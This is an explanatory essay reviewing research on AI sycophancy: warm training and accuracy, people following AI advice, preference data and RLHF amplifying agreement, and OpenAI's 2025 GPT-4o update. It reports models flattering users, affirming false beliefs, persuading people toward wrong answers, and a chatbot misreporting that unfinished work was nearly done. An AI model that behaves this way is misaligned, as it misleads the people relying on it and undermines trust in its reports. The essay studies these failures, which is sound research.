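The headline of the Northeastern article comes from another part of the same experiment. Participants took a personality test beforehand, and the researchers calculated how similar each person was to the assistant:

similarity = 1 − d / √80

Here d is the distance between the two sets of trait scores, the square root of the sum of the five squared differences. Each trait runs from 1 to 5, so d is at most √80. Similarity had a correlation of 0.29 with trust and 0.30 with likeability.

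However, similarity depended heavily on which version a person used. Participants averaged 4.08 for openness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extraversion, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.48 for emotional stability. Someone with exactly these scores would have a similarity of 0.80 to the medium version (counted as 3 on every trait), 0.62 to the high version (5 on every trait) and 0.34 to the low version (1 on every trait).

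Most people therefore resembled the medium version more than the low one, and the medium version also got the best ratings. Similarity and ratings would be correlated even if nobody cared about similarity.

Regression can deal with this by, in effect, comparing people who used the same version. Similarity then explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, and the statistical significance was borderline (p = 0.049 by one test and 0.084 by another). The results for enjoyment, intelligence, likeability and intention to adopt were weaker.

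Even that small remainder may have another cause. Among people who used the high version, those most like it were themselves agreeable and outgoing, and such people might rate any assistant generously. Each participant also used only one version, so the study doesn't show that anyone "prefers to talk to" a similar chatbot. Matching on extraversion didn't help in the experiment by Eder and colleagues either. So there is little reason to think people want an assistant with their own personality.

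### Warm replies that disagree

An assistant can be warm or sycophantic without being both. The one that advised Dana to wait did so kindly, while the advisers that approved of people's bad behaviour were machine-like.

*FIGS* separates warmth from sycophancy with 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair open with the same warm sentence and give the same reasoning about the facts. One then reaches the conclusion the facts support, while the other agrees with the user without checking. A good test for sycophancy should flag only the second reply.

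Another warm reply was to a user who had told a job candidate, Jack, that he was a "shoo-in" before there was a written offer. The reply sympathised with the awkward situation and said the user didn't seem malicious, but it also said the user had done real harm and should admit the mistake to Jack. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged the reply as sycophantic, although it seems about as frank as it could have been.

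### Training models to be warmer

Training a model to be warm may still make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models that ranged from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained the models on the rewritten conversations. To check that the training had made the models warmer, they measured how much more probable a model's replies were after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

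The original and warm models then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. Training the models to be warmer raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, wrong guesses at the answer, or both.

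| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warm model sympathises and agrees that it is flat. An Oxford Internet Institute page with the same title (2026) gives a more dangerous example. Most models call the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

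The paper's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, well above the average rise on any of the four tests. The larger figures presumably come from particular models and kinds of message.

Most of the extra errors reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than sycophancy. Warm models' error rates were about 11 points higher when the user expressed a wrong belief, but they were also about 7 points higher when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 points reflect a greater tendency to agree. Some of the sycophancy may also come from how the researchers defined warm language, which included "validating language", because a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also validate their mistakes.

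### What the controls show

After warm training, the models still did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

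In the most important control, *cold* training, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Errors rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, depending on the model and the kind of message. The researchers conclude that warmth, not the training process, probably caused the damage.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison lacks a neutral version. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained each of three models separately on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone suited the subject. The table shows their results on three of the tests that the earlier study also used, averaged over the three models.

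| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −7 points | −6 points | −5 points |
| Trivia | −7 points | −7 points | −8 points |
| Medicine | −5 points | −5 points | −4 points |

Accuracy fell by about 6 points on average, whatever the tone. Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the long, chatty training conversations and the tests, which consist of single questions.

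If that is right, the cold control could be misleading. Suppose the training itself lowers a model's score by 6 points and a direct style raises it by 6. The cold model would then look unharmed, and warmth would seem to cause all the damage to the warm model.

But the new results don't settle the question, because the experiments differ in several ways. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their three models were small, with about 8 billion parameters, the size that training harmed most in the earlier study. They also made the questions about misconceptions and medicine multiple choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, which makes it easier for a model to soften the truth. On the trivia questions, which were open-ended in both studies, warm training lowered two of the models' scores by 4 points more than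 neutral training did, but lowered the third's by 9 points less.

Prompting a model to be warm avoids the problem because it involves no training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm prompts also reduced accuracy, though by less than warm training and less consistently. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same kind of prompt, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. A small Llama model's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it reason, while its medical reasoning score halved. So warmth probably causes some of the loss in accuracy, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the task, and 7.4 points may overestimate the effect of warmth alone.

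### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

Some of the loss of accuracy seems avoidable. Shi and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. With this prompt, the model scored higher on trivia than with any other they tried, and lost only about 1 point in mathematics.

The researchers tried the same idea in training, with 4,803 new examples. The replies were direct for subjects such as mathematics and law, firm where users wanted agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Both this version and one that was warm throughout reduced factual accuracy much less than the general conversations had. That may be partly because the researchers took the examples from datasets that matched the skills they were testing, so the training material resembled the tests.

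On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, models trained to suit their tone to the subject averaged 61%, while those trained to be uniformly warm averaged 45%. The difference held for all three models and both sets of training data. But uniform warmth may not have lowered the scores, since models trained on the original replies did even worse than the warm ones. The models that suited their tone to the subject may have done better because they learned to be firm.

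Training a model to suit its tone to the subject can also make it less comforting. After training on the general conversations, the models that did this scored lower for empathy than before training, while the uniformly warm models scored higher.

As another remedy, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though neither study tested this. The reply about Jack could be one such example, since it sympathises with the user and then tells them to own up.

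## When trust turns into following advice

People can trust an assistant but ignore its advice, or follow the advice without trusting the assistant much. Most of the experiments on agreement and personality ended when people rated the assistant, so they can't show what people would have done next. Researchers who also recorded behavior found that people readily follow AI advice, often from the first conversation. But unless someone tells them the right answers, people follow a bad advisor about as often as a good one. There is also little evidence that people follow an assistant's advice because they like the assistant.

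### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with the same basic procedure. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

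The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer every time, a mixed advisor did so half the time, and an unhelpful advisor never did. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. Some participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and others never learned it.

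The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, they had little confidence on this question, and the advisor was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor was always wrong.

| Fifth question | Advisor's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
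|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Helpful | 95% | 90% |
| Participant unsure | Mixed | 80% | 88% |
| Participant unsure | Unhelpful | 61% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Helpful | 67% | 38% |
| Participant confident and right | Unhelpful | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the helpful advisor much more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

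The 67% and 21% are evidence that people learn which advisors to trust, as the paper's summary says. But the helpful advisor was wrong on this question too, and two-thirds of its users gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of (95% confident on average).

Participants had good reason to follow the advisor. A common way to estimate a success rate from a few trials is to add one success and one failure, which gives an advisor with four right answers out of four a rate of 5/6, or 83%. Participants had also just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. If a person who is right half the time disagrees with an advisor who is right 83% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the advisor has an 83% chance of being right. So people can make an error by following an assistant's advice even when they trust it only as much as its record justifies.

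The 61% who followed the unhelpful advisor when they were unsure are harder to excuse. They had seen it get four out of four questions wrong, and because each question had only two options, they could have used its advice by picking the other answer.

### Do people follow it more when it is right?

Being right might make an advisor more convincing, apart from any effect of its track record. Jones and colleagues checked this by pooling the conversations in which the advisor's record couldn't affect the comparison. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

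The difference depended on how confident people were in their answers. The estimated advantage of a true argument was about 1 percentage point for someone with 50% confidence and about 17 points for someone with 90% confidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because people tend to consult an assistant about things they aren't sure of. Even when people were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

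Bad arguments also didn't make people less likely to follow the advisor. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who got no feedback accepted 81% of the advisor's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them. They evidently found many of the false arguments unconvincing. Yet on the fifth question, they followed the unhelpful advisor at least as often as others followed the helpful one.

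People's ratings of the advisor also didn't match their behaviour. In the first experiment, people who got feedback rated the unhelpful advisor only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them followed its advice. They could tell that it was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to be misleading them on purpose.

People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation.

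The participants in the first three experiments were students who weren't paid for accuracy, so they may have had little reason to question the advice. Paying people for accuracy only partly solves the problem. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but they almost stopped doing so once they had access to AI advice, even though it was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, they answered more questions than people without AI and got fewer right, yet felt more confident. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and overrule it more, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

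### Human advisors and flattery

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Everyone received feedback. Across the five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time. Having a helpful record instead of a mixed one raised the AI's success rate on the fifth question from 55% to 90%. The human advisors' rate rose from 45% to 51%, which may be due to chance.

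The human advisors knew no more than the people they were advising, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. One human advisor explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A good physics teacher might have done as well as GPT-5, so these results don't show that people trust machines more than experts.

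The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI disagreed with someone, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them. After adjusting for other tactics, the odds of success were 1.83 times as high in conversations with flattery. If 70% of people would switch without flattery, that means 81% would switch with it. Merely acknowledging the person's view, for example by calling it a common thought, was associated with failing to persuade them.

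This is only a correlation, and the AI may have flattered people who were already changing their minds. To reduce that problem, the researchers looked only at the AI's opening message and adjusted for what the participant had just written. The link became stronger, with odds 2.49 times as high. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so some other quality of those conversations could explain the link. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 was highly persuasive on the same questions, though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

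### What sycophantic help costs

Following bad advice did measurable harm in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which 24 students repaired faulty machine-learning programs. The researchers planted four errors in each of two programs. One error was that a program learned from data with ten times as many cases of one kind as of the other. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help.

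The researchers scored each repair from 0% (no better than the broken program) to 100% (as good as fixing all four errors). Students averaged 49.3% with the chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and 4.8% with the one that validated them, which was not clearly better than leaving the program broken.

Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but over-reliance on unhelpful advice made up 47.4% of the work with the validating chatbot and 3% with the correcting one. One student asked the validating chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received code to solve it, and spent several more messages trying to make that code run. The student explained, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

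The correcting chatbot didn't always gain trust when it was right. It told another student that the program was overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data instead of general patterns. The student disagreed, ignored the fix, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted on the fix.

The gap would probably be a different size with ordinary assistants. The researchers gave the solutions to another model working behind the scenes so that the chatbots could recognise misconceptions, which made the correcting chatbot better informed than most. They also encouraged students to start from their own theories, which gave the validating chatbot plenty to agree with. Results varied widely between students. But because the students rated both chatbots equally helpful and reliable, the experiment is good evidence that sycophancy can change what people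 do without changing what they think of the assistant.

### Acting on personal advice

Personal advice is harder to study because people act on it later, if at all. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of conversations contain what users say next but largely leave out their private beliefs and later decisions. Researchers therefore have to ask users afterward whether they followed the advice.

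In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice.

That figure is less striking given that 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's advice about hobbies. People may find most of a chatbot's suggestions easy to follow. But the study relied on self-reports, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Others may have followed advice to do something they had already planned.

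Over 60% of people followed high-stakes advice, about the same share as followed low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign of poorly calibrated trust, but calibration depends on the quality of the advice, not the stakes. Their safety filter and a later manual review identified only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages as potentially harmful, and the filter replaced those before anyone saw them. If nearly all the advice was sensible, following it on serious matters may have been sensible too. The study can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice.

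Overall sycophancy didn't predict whether people followed the chatbot's advice. When the researchers later split sycophancy into its parts, they found that people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them more. This agrees with the link that Jones and colleagues found, but both results are correlational. People also followed surprising advice slightly more often, so distinctive advice doesn't necessarily put them off. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

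Following the advice didn't make people better off than the control group. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

People may become more willing to follow an assistant's advice as they use it more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an assistant about relationships every day for five days. Each day they rated it slightly more competent and useful, felt slightly closer to it, and were slightly more inclined to act on its advice. By the end they felt more comfortable asking AI for advice than asking friends or experts.

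These feelings rose together, but the study can't show that one caused another, because repeated use could have raised them all. Personalisation barely sped up the rise, and people with a personalised assistant were initially less inclined to take its advice. In a test at the end of the week, they were also no more likely than other users to accept impossible suggestions from their assistant. So people don't seem to judge advice less carefully when an assistant knows more about them, at least within five days.

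### Trusted advice and real money

The best test of whether trust leads to action uses decisions with real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told people whether their advisor was an AI or a human, but only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they had talked to a human.

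People rated the AI far more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92) and its advice more convincing (d = 0.91). They also found it more sycophantic (d = 0.63). Yet average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Each person had only one advisor, so "prefer" in the title means higher ratings, not a choice between advisors.

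The AI and human advisors recommended almost the same thing, which may explain why a large gain in trust had no apparent effect on behaviour. When they named a sum, it averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans. Advisors who suggest the same donation should lead people to give the same amount, even if people trust one more than the other.

When asked to make the decision itself, ChatGPT gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it went along with what people already wanted and affirmed their plans 87% of the time, compared with 47% for human advisors. People may have trusted it partly because it dropped its own position, which could have changed their decision.

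The results also don't rule out a modest effect. Judging by the reported averages and test statistic, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raised them by about £1. We also can't tell how closely people followed a suggested sum, because a third of the AI advisors and two-thirds of the human ones never suggested one.

### Using an assistant without trusting it

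People also keep using assistants they consider unreliable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, based on diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Four of the nine researchers, including the lead author, worked at Google or its Jigsaw unit.

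The researchers argue that these people kept using AI because they felt it gave them more *agency*, the ability to take meaningful action and shape the world around them. A man in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism so that he could judge whether his son's clinicians knew their subject. A German flight attendant credited AI with helping her become a DJ.

Errors rarely put such users off. An American business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly told her it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to deliver it, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with bigger things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student was also unconcerned that a chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice, saying "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first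 place."

Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories based on trust can't fully explain how people use AI, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They recruited only daily users, so the study missed anyone who had given up on AI after a bad error. People can also use a chatbot without following its advice. The medical student may check every figure it gives him, which would be a sensible way to use an unreliable tool. The users who reported the greatest gains in agency tended to have unpredictable lives and little support from others, and they used AI for more sensitive matters, so they may have been the least able to cope with a mistake.

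### Confident and hedged wording

An assistant that states an opinion usually sounds surer than one that lays out both sides, so its tone might make people follow it as much as its arguments do. To test tone separately, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a moral scenario with a picture, a model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. They changed only the words that expressed certainty, such as "possibly" in the hedged version and "definitely" in the confident one.

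Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, with odds about 39% lower than for neutral wording. If 60% of readers would report an error in a piece of reasoning worded neutrally, about 48% would do so if it were worded confidently. Confident wording didn't increase agreement with the verdict or trust in the system.

People caught 69% of contradictions in the reasoning but only 39% of cases where it skipped an important step. This is worrying because one-sided answers also mislead by leaving things out. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82), not on whether the reasoning was sound. However, the scenarios were moral ones, on which people had their own opinions. Someone asking about a tax rule has less to compare the answer with, so tone could matter more.

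Hedging can help people reject an AI's wrong answers, but only if the hedges are attached to those answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task that people did with an AI. When the researchers hedged all of the AI's wrong contributions and none of its correct ones, people accepted 34% of the wrong ones, down from 59%, and accepted the correct ones about as often as before.

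A real assistant's uncertainty doesn't perfectly match its errors. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, 69% of its hedges fell on errors and 31% on correct contributions. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points for the errors, a drop that could be due to chance, and by about 37 points for the correct contributions. For every 100 hedges, people accepted about 11 fewer errors (69 × 0.16) and 11 fewer correct contributions (31 × 0.37), so on these figures the hedges did as much harm as good. People were also slightly more likely to accept errors the AI didn't hedge, perhaps because they took the lack of a warning as a good sign.

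An assistant can't earn calibrated trust just by sounding modest. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy, trust and satisfaction. But models' expressions of confidence often aren't reliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research from 2023 in which models gave their confidence as 94% on average, whatever the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better.

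### From liking to trust to reliance

A common worry about sycophancy is that people like an assistant that agrees with them, trust it because they like it, and follow its advice because they trust it. The experiments support some of these steps much better than others.

Most of the experiments that randomly gave people an agreeable or a critical assistant found that agreement raises both liking and trust. It is less certain whether people trust the assistant *because* they like it, since agreement could raise each separately.

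The idea that people follow advice because they trust it is mostly an assumption. In several experiments, trust changed considerably while the influence of similar advice barely changed. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people trusted advice more when they thought a human had written it, but it changed their view of the conflict no more than when they thought it came from AI. People followed fact-checks from politically opposed bots nearly as much as those from bots on their own side. The kind of trust that clearly affects whether people follow advice is a belief about the advisor's accuracy. Jones and colleagues produced this belief by telling people whether the advisor had been right.

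Correlations can't fill the gap. Suppose that liking and trust have a correlation of 0.6, and so do trust and following. It seems to follow that people who like an assistant more will follow it more. But the correlation between liking and following could then be anything from

0.6 × 0.6 − √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = −0.28

to, with a plus sign in place of the minus, 1.00. Only a study that measures liking and following in the same people can narrow this down.

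There is some direct evidence that an assistant's manner affects how much people rely on it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot than with a less warm one, specifically when the chatbot was wrong. It also describes how misplaced trust can go uncorrected. Participants with high trust were keen to use the chatbot but not outside sources, so they either didn't check its facts or checked them by asking the same chatbot.

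People's confidence in their own answer predicts whether they follow advice, and does so more consistently than how much they like the advisor. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, confident people were harder to persuade. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that 27% of its participants thought their own pension portfolio beat the recommended one on both return and risk, although only 3% were right. Those who wrongly thought so followed the recommendation less closely. Participants gave these opinions after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. Rathje and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their views. If confidence does make people resist advice, that certainty could make them less willing to listen when someone else later gives them better advice.

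## How user approval shapes the assistants companies ship

A company can end up selling a sycophantic assistant without wanting to. The *incentive argument* explains how, from three premises:

1. Users reward agreement with higher ratings, more use or more loyalty.
2. Companies train on that reward, use it to decide which version to release, or compete for it.
3. Opposing pressures, such as bad publicity, are too weak to cancel it out.

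If all three are true, we should expect assistants to become more agreeable than is good for their users. Cheng and colleagues argue something similar. They think that people may be drawn to sycophantic assistants because they trust them more, that users' positive feedback can make those assistants more sycophantic, and that developers have little reason to intervene because sycophancy drives engagement.

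The experiments only partly support the premise about users. People usually rate an agreeable assistant above a critical one, and 54.6% picked a sycophantic assistant over two less validating ones. But neither Naveed and Fain nor Conlon and Schwardmann found that people wanted more sycophancy than an ordinary assistant provides. If this is true of users in general, a company would lose approval by making its assistant more critical and gain little by making it more flattering. These incentives would keep assistants about as sycophantic as they are now.

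### Agreement in preference data

Training is the most direct way for approval to shape an assistant, so it matters whether preference data favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic, the company where most of them worked. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, and then predicted which answer people had preferred:

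P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if the first answer has more of a feature, −1 if the second does, and 0 if the two answers don't differ. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature. The formula predicted the preferred answer 71.3% of the time on pairs the researchers had set aside, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data.

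Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, because no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points (from 50% to 56%, for example). People also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of many candidate answers. Picking from more candidates increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. But the chosen answers were less truthful than those picked using the same preference model when the user's prompt explicitly asked for the truth.

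However, an answer that matches the user's beliefs may simply be correct. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Their paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, covers HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

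| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference was reasonable. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when the user made a valid factual claim, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 14 to 15 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter.

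The exception is moral and interpersonal claims that the language model judged invalid. For these, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The strongest preference for unwarranted agreement therefore came from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on a public website, and it came on the kind of question where Cheng and colleagues found that approval does harm. The researchers also point out that a model trained mostly on valid claims may learn that agreement is good without learning when it is appropriate.

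### How training magnifies a small bias

Training can turn a slight preference, such as 55% to 45%, into a much larger one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train on preference data. As with typicality bias, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model.

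In the simplest case, a user states a false belief, every answer that agrees scores a, and every answer that corrects the user scores c. If a share p of the original model's answers agreed, the odds of agreement after training are

p / (1 − p) × e^((a − c) / β)

Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of pairs. The difference in scores is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. After training with a penalty of β = 0.25, the model agrees 49% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it agrees 76% of the time. If raters had instead preferred the correction in 55% of pairs, agreement would have fallen to 16% with β = 0.25. So training exaggerates a slight preference among raters, whether they favor agreement or correction.

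Real scores vary from answer to answer, so the effect of training depends on the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers and among corrections. The highest scores heavily influence these averages. A few agreeing answers that raters score very highly can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average. The effect disappears if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because there are almost no agreeing answers to amplify.

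Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's wrong answer above correction. For each factual question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested or defended, and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several new replies, picking from more replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The support for the incentive argument is therefore mixed, because correcting replies usually scored higher, but a company that trained on these reward models would still make its assistant more sycophantic on a large minority of questions. Companies' own reward models may do better or worse.

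Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception. Chatbot Arena voters do this, as do ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

The researchers also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would keep the trained model at the original 30%. But the company would need a reliable way to detect when the user is wrong. It might be able to do this for dates and sums, but it could hardly do so for Dana's plan to resign.

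Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had searched for 20 values likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

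### Leaderboards and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a public ranking, which companies quote when they launch a model. It calculates scores much as a reward model does, so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often each wins. Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so in 2024 the site introduced *style control*, which estimates this taste separately:

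P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ(z_A − z_B)))

Here s is a model's score, z measures the length and formatting of its answer, and γ is how much voters care about them. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's longer answers give it an advantage of 0.4 on this scale. A then wins 60% of the votes. It ranks about 70 points higher than B on the chess-style scale the site uses without style control, and the two tie with it.

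Style control of this kind doesn't adjust for agreement. In the Meta team's sample, the more agreeable answers won 59% of their votes. A model that was always more agreeable than its opponent and won at that rate would lead by about 60 points. That is an upper estimate of sycophancy's effect, since agreeable answers often win for good reasons, such as being right.

In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had taken second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by user votes. This was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and when they tested the public version, it ranked around 30th. The episode is good evidence that a company can tune a model to win votes and that at least one has. It is weaker evidence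 about sycophancy, because the experimental version was also wordier and chattier and used a lot of emojis.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval making an assistant more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, began withdrawing it three days later, and published two accounts of what went wrong.

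In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's fuller explanation. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

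User approval had shaped GPT-4o well before this. According to published notes on *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People inside the company called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied on it heavily didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

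Before the April release, OpenAI ran its usual tests. The automated ones looked good, though none measured sycophancy. The signs were also positive in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

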